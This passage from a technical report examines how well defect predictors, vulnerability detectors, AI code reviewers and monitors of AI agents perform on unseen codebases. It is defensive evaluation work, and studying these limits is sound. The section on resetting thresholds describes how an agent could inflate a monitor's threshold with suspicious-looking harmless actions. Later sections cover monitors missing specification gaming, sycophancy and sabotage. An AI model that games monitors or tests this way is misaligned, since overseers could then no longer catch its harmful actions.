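| NASA (12) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| AEEEM (5) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| NetGene (4) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the Jureczko collection, by far the largest, alignment hardly changed how well the predictors ranked files, but it greatly improved their yes-or-no classifications. Without alignment, the predictors already ranked the files in roughly the right order, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. In the two smallest of these collections, AEEEM and NetGene, alignment improved the ranking too. On ReLink, the fifth collection, the predictors performed better with untreated data than with aligned data.

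The few results that reached 75% on precision, catch rate and accuracy together came mostly from tiny projects. Ten of the 86 releases had at least one method that passed all three thresholds, but nine of those releases had fewer than 100 files or classes, where chance affects results more. The best published methods passed on four releases each, as did flagging everything, which passes wherever at least three-quarters of the items are defective. Predictors trained on a project's own data passed on 13 releases, so moving between projects was only part of the problem.

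The benchmark also showed that the choice of test projects can inflate a method's score. Many papers used a small selection from the Jureczko collection. When Herbold and colleagues considered only ten releases that an earlier paper had selected, the average G-measure over all methods rose from 0.38 to 0.43. A vendor that publishes a monitor's catch rate on a few chosen repositories could overstate it in the same way, even unintentionally.

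Two further results count against elaborate filtering. Peters, Menzies and Marcus withdrew a 2013 paper on a variant of the nearest-neighbour filter, and Herbold and colleagues knew of no later evidence that the variant worked. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study by Bin and colleagues that tried more ways of selecting training items and found that selection was unnecessary.

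### Flagging everything, or sorting by size

Median alignment did best on accuracy but badly in Herbold's cost benchmark, where flagging everything had a lower average cost than using the predictors. With a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 15 for a missed defect, alignment averaged 2.92 per item on the Jureczko collection, compared with 0.53 for flagging everything and 3.84 for tossing a coin.

The threshold explains much of this. If an item has a probability p of being defective, flagging it has an expected penalty of 1 − p and passing it has an expected penalty of 15p, so a team should flag anything with a probability above 1/16, or about 6%. Most of the methods used a threshold of around 50%. In a collection where a third of the files are defective, few will fall below 6%, so flagging everything is close to the best policy. The two methods that came closest to it were the only two that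 took the penalties into account during training.

But thresholds can't explain all of it. When a team inspected only the riskiest 20% of the code, none of the methods found significantly more defects than starting with the smallest files, which found 32% to 34% of the defects. Starting with the smallest files lets a team inspect more files for the same number of lines.

*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018), by Zhou and colleagues, used module size as the main baseline for judging published defect-prediction methods. One of their two models treats larger modules as more likely to be defective, the other treats smaller ones as more likely, and neither needs training data. They compared these models with the results reported in earlier papers, using the same data and measures. Sorting by size did about as well as most of the published methods, or better. They recommended that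 anyone proposing a new method first compare it with sorting by size.

Chen and colleagues tested five methods that match differently named measurements. On 34 projects and six measures, these methods did not do significantly better than the size models. The two approaches found partly different defects, so a team might find more by combining them, though there were some defects that neither found.

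Sorting by size assumes only that the link between size and defects points the same way in every project. It also provides a baseline for judging an AI monitor. In the earlier example of small and large changes, the monitor caught 68% of the source's defects, but flagging every large change would have caught 67%. The monitor is worth having there only if it raises fewer false alarms than the rule's 19% or finds defects that the rule misses. If a vendor reports a catch rate without this comparison, readers can't tell how much of it comes from large changes containing more bugs.

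### What language models change

Language models make several of these remedies unnecessary. A model that reads code doesn't need a table of measurements, so nobody has to align medians or guess which columns in two projects correspond. It can also be used without defect history from a source project.

Catch rates still varied widely between repositories in the 2026 PROBE experiments, even within one language, although the general-purpose models tested weren't trained on any one source project. Mismatched measurements were therefore only one obstacle to transfer. Some projects' defects are harder to recognize, and none of the remedies for older predictors makes them easier to see.

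### Resetting a monitor's threshold

Language models still have the same problem with thresholds as older predictors, and it can be severe. One older method in the benchmark of 24 used its training data to choose the model that caught at least 70% of defects with the least code to inspect. On NetGene, its F1 score averaged 0.00 to two decimal places, so it caught almost no defects.

A team can reset a monitor's threshold without labels by running the monitor on a few thousand recent changes from the target codebase, sorting them by suspicion score and choosing a threshold that flags the same share of changes as in the source codebase. If the monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the team can prompt it for a score, or run it several times on each change and count how often it flags the change.

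This reset works if the monitor's scores are all higher or lower on the new codebase but still rank changes equally well, and if the same share of changes is defective. The monitor in the first section's two-by-two table flagged 2.755% of changes and caught 77.5% of defects. If its scores were all lower on a new codebase, the old threshold would flag too few changes, and the reset would bring the catch rate back to 77.5%. But if 4% of the new codebase's changes are defective, up from 1%, a monitor that flags 2.755% of changes can catch at most 69% of the defects, even if every alert is correct.

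A more serious weakness is that nearly all of the scores belong to sound changes. Suppose the target's defects are better hidden and score lower than the source's did, while sound changes score the same as before. If only 1% of changes are defective, the overall distribution of scores barely changes, so the reset leaves the threshold almost where it was. The catch rate falls, and an operator can't detect the drop from the unlabelled scores. Resetting by the share flagged therefore mostly controls false alarms.

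Even a perfectly chosen threshold can't make up for a poor ranking. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on banking tasks missed most attacks. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold could have brought the catch rate back to 80%, but it would have raised the false alarm rate from about 1% to about 13%. That could be too many interruptions for a monitor that blocks an agent's commands.

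With labelled defects from the target, a team can set the threshold for a chosen catch rate. If it has 50 known defects and wants to catch 80%, it picks a score that 40 of them exceed. The margin of error on that catch rate is about 11 percentage points either way, provided that the 50 are typical of the target's defects. If people found them because they were easy to see, the threshold would be too high. The team is then carrying over only the monitor's ability to rank changes, and no longer the source's catch rate.

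Frequent automatic resets of the threshold can hide a rise in harmful actions. If a monitor always flags the most suspicious 2% of an agent's actions, such a rise pushes the threshold up, and the number of alerts stays the same instead of growing. An agent could also raise the threshold deliberately by taking many harmless actions that look suspicious. A team that needs to notice such changes should set the threshold from a period it has checked and keep it fixed until it has checked another.

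## AI detectors and monitors tested on unseen projects and languages

Unlike the older defect predictors, newer detectors are neural networks that read the code itself, and their developers have reported catch rates and F1 scores of up to 99%. Several of these detectors did worse in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which tested them on entire codebases and not only on the commits that fixed a vulnerability. How well a score predicts a detector's performance on a new codebase depends on how the testers chose their test code.

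### Splitting code into training and test sets

Most testers have used a random split. They pool functions from many projects, shuffle them, train the detector on about 80% and test it on some of the rest. But Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found many commits that fixed one flaw in the same way in several functions. A random split puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set, so a detector can score well by recognizing code it saw in training.

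A stricter test holds out whole projects, so the detector is tested only on projects it didn't train on. Testers can also train on older code and test on newer code, or leave a whole programming language out of training. A team moving a monitor to a new codebase needs results from held-out projects, because a split by date can put the same project in both the training and test sets.

*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tests the same simple detectors with a random split and with a split by project. The 10% of the code that one detector ranked as most suspicious contained 15.6% of the vulnerable functions with the random split and 10.5% with the split by project, barely more than the 10% expected from a random ranking.

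Language models trained as detectors can fail in the same way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) tests models that detect commits that fix vulnerabilities. On unseen projects, with a strict limit on false alarms, models that saw only the changed lines missed 97% to 99% of these commits. They had learned patterns specific to the training projects, some of which were just characteristic words. The study also shows that results from splitting the data by date are hard to interpret, because later test periods had a larger share of commits from unseen projects and a smaller share of security fixes. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that vulnerabilities had changed.

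### PrimeVul and the fall in scores

Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul to correct faults in earlier ones. In BigVul, the most popular of these, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were exact copies of training functions, and another dataset had 18.9%. BigVul's makers had also labelled every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although such commits often change other code. Only about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were.

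PrimeVul counts a function as vulnerable only if it is the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. Manual checks found 86% to 92% of these labels correct. The team removed copies and split the data by date, with the newest tenth for testing. They then trained StarCoder2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on each dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 score | Catch rate with at most 0.5% false alarms |
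|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 31% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 3% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 10% |

The last column is a better guide than F1, which also falls when vulnerabilities are rarer. Exact copies can explain only part of the fall from 31% to 3%, because even if the detector caught every copied function in BigVul, it still caught about 21% of the others. Wrong labels probably matter more. Three-quarters of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions are mislabelled, so the 31% mostly measures how well the detector reproduced the labelling rule, and we shouldn't treat it as a catch rate that later fell to 3%.

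Training on PrimeVul's better data raised the catch rate only to 10%. Ding and colleagues also tested detectors on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. StarCoder2 judged both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than guessing. These results come from 2024 models that saw one function at a time. PrimeVul also doesn't hold out whole projects, so even its stricter results may overstate how well a detector would work on a new project.

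Later studies found similar drops on other test sets. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), a model trained on BigVul was 77.6% accurate on BigVul's own test functions but 51.9% accurate on an independent set, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained on a cleaner dataset, TitanVul, scored 58.3% on TitanVul's own test functions and 78.8% on the independent set. A low score on a dataset's own test functions may therefore just mean that those functions are hard to classify.

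*From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested trained detectors on vulnerabilities newer than their training data. Some caught nearly all of them, but about 98% of their alerts were false. Others, trained on BigVul, raised fewer false alarms but missed far more vulnerabilities. No F1 score exceeded 9%. PrimeVul was still a common benchmark in September 2026, when *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) used its pairs to compare detectors.

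### Cleaner data and longer context

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, attribute much of the drop on new code to wrong labels, duplicates, unbalanced data and models that read too little of each function. They assembled VulGate, a cleaned dataset of 236,663 C and C++ functions from 792 projects, about half of them vulnerable. They trained two small language models on it and measured these catch rates:

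| Test code | Vulnerable functions | UniXcoder-Base-Nine | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulGate's own test split | 11,726 | 90% | 89% |
| PrimeVul | 7,422 | 91% | 87% |
| Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 | 78 | 64% | 82% |
| Functions written by Claude | 150 | 50% | 10% |

Safdar and colleagues call the PrimeVul result a breakthrough in generalization. They removed functions that also appeared in their training data, but they didn't hold out projects, and VulGate and PrimeVul share many sources. It is also unclear exactly what the test contained, because PrimeVul as published has only 6,968 vulnerable functions.

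Safdar and colleagues compare their F1 score of 89% on PrimeVul with the 21% that Ding and colleagues got from a related UniXcoder model. A further problem with this comparison is that half of Safdar's test functions were vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of Ding's. The published figures imply that Safdar's model flagged about 14% of the functions that weren't vulnerable. With Ding's share of vulnerable functions, its precision would be about 15% and its F1 score about 26%, close to Ding's 21%.

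The catch rates still differ greatly. By the same kind of calculation, Ding's model caught about 16% of vulnerable functions and flagged 1% of sound ones. If its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold allowing 14% false alarms would have raised its catch rate to about 61%, still well below Safdar's 91%. Better data, longer context and shared projects could each explain the remaining gap.

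The experiments isolate only the effect of context length. When UniXcoder-Base-Nine read 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) of each function instead of 512, its catch rate on BigVul rose from 89.7% to 92.8%. The older UniXcoder-Base's rate rose from 85.0% to 91.4%. Both gains are on familiar data, so they don't show how much a longer context would help on a new codebase. Nobody retrained the models with only the duplicates or only the wrong labels put back, so it is unknown how much of the drop each caused.

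The Linux test is the most relevant of the four for a team with new code, though it is small. UniXcoder-Base-Nine caught 50 of 78 vulnerabilities (64%, give or take about 11 points), so the fall from 90% is too large to be chance. It flagged only about 0.2% of the sound Linux functions, compared with 12% in its home test. Its scores may be lower on Linux code, in which case a lower threshold would recover some of the loss. Linux's sound functions may also have been easier to classify than VulGate's, many of which are repaired versions of vulnerable ones. The ranking of the models changed too, as CodeBERT caught more of the Linux vulnerabilities than UniXcoder-Base-Nine, with more false alarms, but very few of the vulnerabilities written by Claude.

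### Searching whole projects

A single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave detectors entire projects. They measured catch rates on 265 known vulnerabilities, then ran the same tools on 24 actively maintained projects or modules to see how many warnings were false. The table shows four of the tools. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, RepoAudit is a language-model pipeline built to find vulnerabilities, and CodeQL is a conventional analyser that follows written rules.

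| Tool | Caught, C/C++ (of 110) | Caught, Java (of 155) | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 (60%) | 99 (64%) | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 (59%) | 127 (82%) | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 2 (2%) | not applicable | 95% | not applicable |
| CodeQL | 15 (14%) | 22 (14%) | 86% | 77% |

RepoAudit caught 2 vulnerabilities and Codex caught 66, though both used the same model. RepoAudit's developers had tested it on only four known Linux vulnerabilities, each contained in one function. Li and colleagues traced all of RepoAudit's misses to two causes. It either lacked information about what a project-specific function did or never examined the place where the code called that function. For instance, the Linux kernel has its own function for reserving memory for network messages, and a tool that doesn't recognize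 this function can't detect that the memory is never released.

The team then supplied the names of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory and repeated the test on the same 50 memory leaks. RepoAudit's catches rose from 0 to 24, CodeQL's from 3 to 28, Codex's from 34 to 45, and Claude Code's from 40 to 48. The gains show how much catch rates depend on what a tool knows about a project. Developers can supply such a list for their own code, but a catch rate measured with the list doesn't apply to a codebase without one.

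A project's coding habits also affect how many false warnings a tool raises. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about missing checks for null pointers in gpac, a multimedia project. Of these, 4,827 arose because gpac's developers rely on certain functions never to return a null pointer and so leave out the check.

The low false-warning rates for Codex deserve some caution because the researchers could not check every warning by hand and had Codex itself decide which were real. People reviewed 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94%, but a tool may repeat its mistakes when it judges its own warnings. The 9% figure for C and C++ comes from just 22 warnings. The study has no catch rate for the 24 live projects because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities they contain.

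### The same detector in different languages

Claude Code caught 82% of the Java vulnerabilities and 59% of those in C and C++, but the two sets contained different kinds of flaw. The Java set included command injection and unsafe file paths, while the C and C++ set consisted of memory errors. The most similar flaws are memory leaks in C and C++ and resource leaks in Java, where a program fails to close a file or connection. Claude Code caught 40 of the 50 memory leaks and 45 of the 50 resource leaks, a difference small enough to be chance. When given the list of project functions, it caught 48 of the 50 memory leaks. Much of the apparent gap between languages may therefore come from the kinds of flaw and from project-specific names.

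Detectors also differ in which languages they handle best. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports GPT-4o scores of 0.89 on C, 0.82 on C++ and 0.63 on Java, while two other detectors, LineVul and VulCurator, did better on Java than on C and C++. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), models generally did better on C and JavaScript than on C++ and Python when a file had one vulnerability. The best model caught 94.4% of these single vulnerabilities in C, but catch rates in C fell steeply as the number of vulnerabilities per file rose. A buyer can't apply one standard adjustment for moving from C to Java, because whether performance rises or falls, and by how much, depends on the detector and the code.

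*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports the most encouraging result on unseen languages. It describes a model trained to reason about vulnerabilities before giving a verdict. This training included no Java, yet the model's F1 score was 0.87 on Java, higher than its 0.72 on Python and 0.74 on C. A version trained without the reasoning scored 0.73 on Java. The full model's Python score fell by less than 1% on kinds of flaw missing from the training data, while the score of the version without reasoning fell by 38%.

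A higher score on an unseen language than on familiar ones suggests that the Java test was easier, so we can't use that score to measure how much the model lost by not training on Java. Comparing the two versions is more informative because both were tested on the same data. General language models are also pretrained on a great deal of Java, so leaving it out of later training doesn't make the language new to them.

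### Code reviewers across repositories

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI code reviewers on public pull requests from about 190,000 repositories. It counted a reviewer's suggestion as useful if the developer then acted on it. Its version of the catch rate takes the issues developers fixed after a review and measures the share that the reviewer had pointed out. CodeRabbit had the highest rate, at 49.9%.

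The size of a change mattered more than its language. F1 scores were nearly 28 points lower on changes of at least 1,000 lines than on changes of at most 50 lines, almost entirely because the tools caught fewer issues. This happened with every tool. Scores varied less across languages and subject areas than across tools within any one language or subject area. An organization whose developers submit large changes should therefore expect a lower catch rate than the published average, whichever tool it uses.

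Zhang and colleagues also tested the reviewers on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. For the 11 tools in both tests, the correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for F1, so a tool's F1 rank in one test did not help predict its rank in the other. Both correlations are uncertain with only 11 tools, and the 95% interval for the precision correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94.

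The two tests give different results because a miss means something different in each. The experts tried to list every issue, while developers fixed only what seemed worth fixing. A developer may also fix something only because the AI reviewer mentioned it, which adds to the reviewer's catches, and a flaw that nobody notices never counts as a miss. The catch rate based on developers' fixes is therefore probably higher than the share of all defects that the reviewer catches.

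### A low catch rate or a poor set of labels

A fall in the measured catch rate can come from the labels alone. If a share a of the items labelled defective really are, then

measured catch rate = a × true catch rate + (1 − a) × share of mislabelled items flagged.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real defects and flags 5% of sound items mislabelled as defective. If 92% of the defect labels are right, as in the more accurately labelled part of PrimeVul, its measured catch rate is 74%. If 60% are right, as in the earlier dataset DiverseVul, the measured rate is 50%. That is a 24-point drop with no change in how well the monitor works.

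A team can tell the two cases apart by manually examining the misses. In the second case, 38 of every 50 misses would be sound code. The team should examine the catches too, because a detector trained on bad labels may have learned to repeat their errors, as probably happened with BigVul. The detector's measured catch rate would then be too high.

When a list of defects is taken from human review comments, a monitor's catch rate can look too low, because people comment on many things that a monitor isn't meant to flag. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 52% of the human findings that an AI reviewer missed concerned local conventions, style or typing errors, according to the author's own classification. If the same share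 of misses in SWE-PRBench were of this sort, excluding them would raise the 31% to about 48%.

Poor labels can't be the whole explanation for low catch rates, because rates can stay low even on stricter lists of defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses 584 known defects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it and judged detectable in review. The best systems found only about a third of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

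Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of similar comments that were missing from the experts' list of 136 issues, each raised by at least three kinds of tool. If these comments are right, the tools' measured precision was too low, because real findings counted as false alarms. Their measured catch rate was probably too high, because the list also leaves out issues that nobody has found yet. Each time someone reviewed the same 50 pull requests again, they found more issues.

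### Monitors that watch agents

Monitors of AI agents have to detect more varied behaviour than vulnerability detectors do. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour in coding, reasoning and question answering, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that had lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms.

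Miss rates and false alarm rates both varied with the type of misbehaviour. Monitors most easily caught open violations of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code. They often missed sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt had led a model to a wrong answer, but raised few false alarms in those cases. Specification gaming, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the intended task, fell between the two.

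Monitors asked to quote evidence for their verdicts missed fewer open violations but raised far more false alarms. The instruction did little to help them catch sycophancy, perhaps because no single passage shows it. The same instruction can therefore improve a monitor on one organization's mix of misbehaviour and mainly add false alarms on another's.

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%, and was still 70% when the model was trained on the full collection of 153,581 examples. A vendor that trains a monitor on examples of known sabotage could therefore make it worse at catching other kinds, and a test using sabotage similar to the training examples wouldn't reveal this.

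Rankings of monitor models can also change with the task. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on finding choices in an agent's work that a user should check. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Luna on every measure at finding behaviour that the written requirements had left open, but Luna was ahead on every measure at finding decisions that real users later objected to. In both comparisons, the models read the material directly, without the researchers' method for organizing it.

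An agent's scaffold, the software that gives its model tools and returns the results, may also matter. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that inspects a coding agent's work every few steps and offers advice or makes the agent redo a step. They tested it on 300 bug-fixing tasks with two scaffolds. The share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 42% on mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and from 24% to 40% on Moatless, which provides 11 structured tools.

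Cadence ranked first among the monitors on both scaffolds, but the order below it changed. LivePlan, which looks for set patterns of actions, ranked second on Moatless, where its gap to Cadence could be due to chance. On mini-swe-agent, it ranked below two simple monitors with fixed schedules. LivePlan also needed a new set of rules for Moatless, whereas Cadence worked on both scaffolds without such changes.

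The scaffolds led to different errors. Of the 31 serious tool mistakes that Cadence corrected, 29 occurred on mini-swe-agent. In 23 failed tasks, all on Moatless, the monitor could not catch anything because the agent finished before the first inspection. This happened because Moatless can carry out several actions in one turn.

These results don't provide a catch rate, because a monitor can spot an error that the agent then fails to fix. In 120 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the monitor gave correct advice but the agent didn't carry it out properly. The benefit also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5-mini, the share of solved tasks rose by less than five percentage points, partly because that agent took fewer steps and so interacted with the monitor less often.

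### Whether broadly trained models have escaped the problem

Language models with broad training are not trained on just one codebase, so many people would expect their catch rate to drop little on a new one. Results from general coding agents partly support this. In Li's study, Codex and Claude Code caught far more than most of the purpose-built tools, despite having no special training for the projects. Unlike the detectors that learned one project's vocabulary, these agents can look up an unfamiliar function and work out what it does.

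Li and colleagues found that both agents they tested tended to miss vulnerabilities in larger files. In one C file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified the project's own memory allocation function. The catch rate therefore depends on how easily the agent can find the relevant facts in a given codebase.

The program around the model can matter more than the model's training. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reviewing program found 48 of the 136 listed issues with each of three combinations of models, though not the same 48 each time. With a simpler program that reviewed each change in a single pass, catch rates differed by 15 points between four families of models. Instructions matter too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), GPT-4's F1 score on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 was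 0.44 with a plain prompt and 0.78 with further training and worked examples in the prompt.

Memorization is a more serious problem for this view because it affects the tests themselves. If a model was trained on most public code, its training data may include the test projects and their fixes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, went out of use in February 2026 after leading models turned out to reproduce its reference fixes word for word. Holding out a project when training a detector doesn't help if the underlying model was already trained on that project. Li's 265 known vulnerabilities come from published datasets, so the agents' catch rates could be too high for the same reason. Most of the live projects in that study used code newer than the models' training data, but the study gives no catch rate for the live projects.

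Private code avoids this problem, since a general model is unlikely to have seen it, but Zhang and colleagues had only public repositories. As a partial check, they looked at pull requests that a second person had reviewed in repositories with several contributors. The tools' rankings stayed similar, with a correlation of at least 0.78. This offers some reassurance to a company choosing between the tools, but it doesn't show what share of defects any of them would catch in the company's own code. Zhang and colleagues propose using anonymized data from organizations to compare matched public and private projects.

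## Planted defects and natural ones

A tester who suspects that a model has memorized public bugs can plant new ones in working code and count how many the monitor flags. Many published catch rates come from tests like this, including nearly all of those for deliberate sabotage by AI agents.

### Why testers plant defects

Natural defects are rare. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite a ratio of about one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones. Natural defects are also slow to collect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, started with 1,179 changes that the developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes. After they dropped versions that wouldn't compile, 836 remained. They could reproduce the bug in 437 of these, and could also separate the fix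 from unrelated edits in 357 of those. They did this separation by hand, then repeated it with a different reviewer. A tool generated 230,000 artificial faults from the same programs.

Natural sabotage is even scarcer. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that leading models rarely scheme on their own, so researchers who want examples have to induce the behavior.

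Planting defects also lets testers count the misses, because they know about every defect they planted. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a tool that plants bugs in real programs to estimate the catch rates of static analysers, which examine code without running it.

### Planting as an intervention

Tangled functions are easier to get wrong than short ones, so natural defects are concentrated in error-prone files. A tester who picks files at random and plants a defect in each removes the code's influence on where defects occur. In Pearl's notation, this test measures P(flag | do(defective)), which is how often the monitor catches a defect planted in a typical file. The catch rate for natural defects is P(flag | defective). The two rates differ if the features of code that make defects more likely also make them harder to catch.

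Suppose a codebase has simple and complex files:

| Code | Catch rate | Share of files | Share of natural defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Complex | 50% | 20% | 70% |

Random planting gives a catch rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The natural rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. A team that relies on the first figure expects 18 misses in every 100 defects and gets 38. This happens even if the team planted the defects in its own codebase and uses the monitor only there.

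The gap equals the difference in catch rates multiplied by the difference in shares, (90% − 50%) × (0.7 − 0.2), or 20 percentage points. It disappears if the monitor does equally well in both kinds of file, or if complex files have only a proportional share of the defects. If the monitor does better where defects are concentrated, the gap changes sign and random planting makes the monitor look worse than it is.

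To correct for this, the tester can put 70% of the planted defects in complex files. Planting at random and reweighting the results also gives 62%, but less precisely. With 200 defects planted at random, only about 40 land in complex files, and the margin of sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way. Planting in proportion to the natural defects cuts that margin to about 6 points.

Either way, the tester needs to know where natural defects occur, and must usually rely on the project's bug history alone. Suppose people eventually find 80% of the defects in simple files and 40% of those in complex ones. Only 54% of the defects in the history would then be in complex files, and the corrected catch rate would be 68%, which removes about two-thirds of the error.

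Proportional planting puts defects in the right files, but it doesn't make them resemble natural ones. A planted defect is often a single altered line, while a natural defect in complex code may come from a misunderstanding of how several parts work together. If the monitor catches 50% of planted defects in complex files but only 30% of natural ones there, its overall catch rate on natural defects is 48%, while the corrected test would still give 62%.

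### Small mutations and real faults

Just and colleagues tested whether artificial faults called mutants can stand in for real ones. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made automatically, such as a different operator or a deleted statement. They studied test suites, which detect a fault when a test fails, rather than monitors that read code.

For each real fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. For 73% of the faults, adding such a test also exposed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. About another 10% would have needed better ways of generating mutants. For the remaining 17%, they saw no mutation that would have helped. Most of these faults were badly designed algorithms, which small edits to correct code can't imitate.

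The team then generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. For each of 194 real faults, they compared suites that detected the fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that detected the fault exposed significantly more mutants in 182 cases. In any one pair of suites, though, the suite that detected the fault had the better mutant score only about 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the program.

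These results support using mutants to compare test suites. They don't show that a suite which exposes 80% of mutants will expose 80% of real faults, and Just and colleagues didn't use the absolute scores. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can expose them. The earlier evidence they review on absolute rates is also mixed. One study of a program with 5,905 lines found that test suites exposed about the same share of mutants as of real faults. Another team repeated the study with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

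A monitor that reads code may respond to mutants quite differently from a test suite. But if 17% of natural defects had no planted counterpart and the monitor caught 90% of the rest, its overall catch rate would be between 75% and 92%, depending on how many of the 17% it caught.

### Where planting tools put their bugs

Fuzzers search for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also had a total of 50 natural bugs that people had already reported publicly. The fuzzers found hundreds of planted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones.

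The experimental setup explains part of this. Most of the natural bugs were visible only with a memory checker, which the team had left off. Many of the bugs in tcpdump, a network tool, also required command-line options that the experiments didn't use.

Location probably matters too. A planting tool must ensure that some input can trigger each bug, so it puts bugs along a path that a known input already takes. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In one of them, a program that identifies file types, every planted bug was that close, while two natural bugs were at least two functions further on. Other researchers had fuzzed this program for years, so the natural bugs that were easy to reach had probably been fixed. Similarly, when a monitor runs after tests and human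 review, the natural defects that reach it have already survived those checks, while newly planted ones haven't been through them.

Planted bugs can also contain clues that natural bugs lack. Many of the bugs in these experiments crashed the program when part of the input matched a particular number written in the program itself. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a list of the constants in each program, and 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it one. Natural bugs seldom depend so directly on a single constant, so the improvement mostly reflects how the planting tool works.

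### Detectors trained on planted bugs

He et al. trained a small language model on randomly planted bugs to detect when a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was close to perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in that test set with real ones from GitHub, the catch rate fell by 56% and precision by 7%. They then added enough correct code to imitate the natural rate of bugs, and precision dropped to 3%.

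A tester who had made both changes at once and looked only at precision could have blamed everything on false alarms.

Where the bugs were and what they looked like both changed in the swap, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The drop is also probably larger than it would be for a general language model, because this detector was trained on the same kind of planted bug used in the first test. He and colleagues narrowed the gap by training it further on several hundred real bugs from repositories not used in testing.

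Planted bugs also vary in how hard they are to detect, depending on how they were made. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) compares several ways of generating them. Bugs from one method, BugFarm, were harder to detect than the others, both for detectors trained on real bugs and for those trained on artificial ones. In the same experiments, detectors trained on real bugs did worse on artificial bugs than detectors trained on artificial bugs did. A catch rate on planted defects is therefore incomplete without a description of how they were made.

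### CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Its developers tested it on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, and in those tests the inserted bugs were harder.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs. They were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but the team didn't enforce this strictly. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers where an earlier reviewer had described a clear problem. Human reviewers wrote complete critiques more often for the natural bugs, and the inserted bugs were more severe on average.

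The natural set was easy partly because somebody had already noticed every bug in it.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT mainly on inserted bugs. A version trained only by reinforcement learning, without the search step OpenAI added later, improved on ChatGPT more for inserted bugs than for natural ones. It had learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

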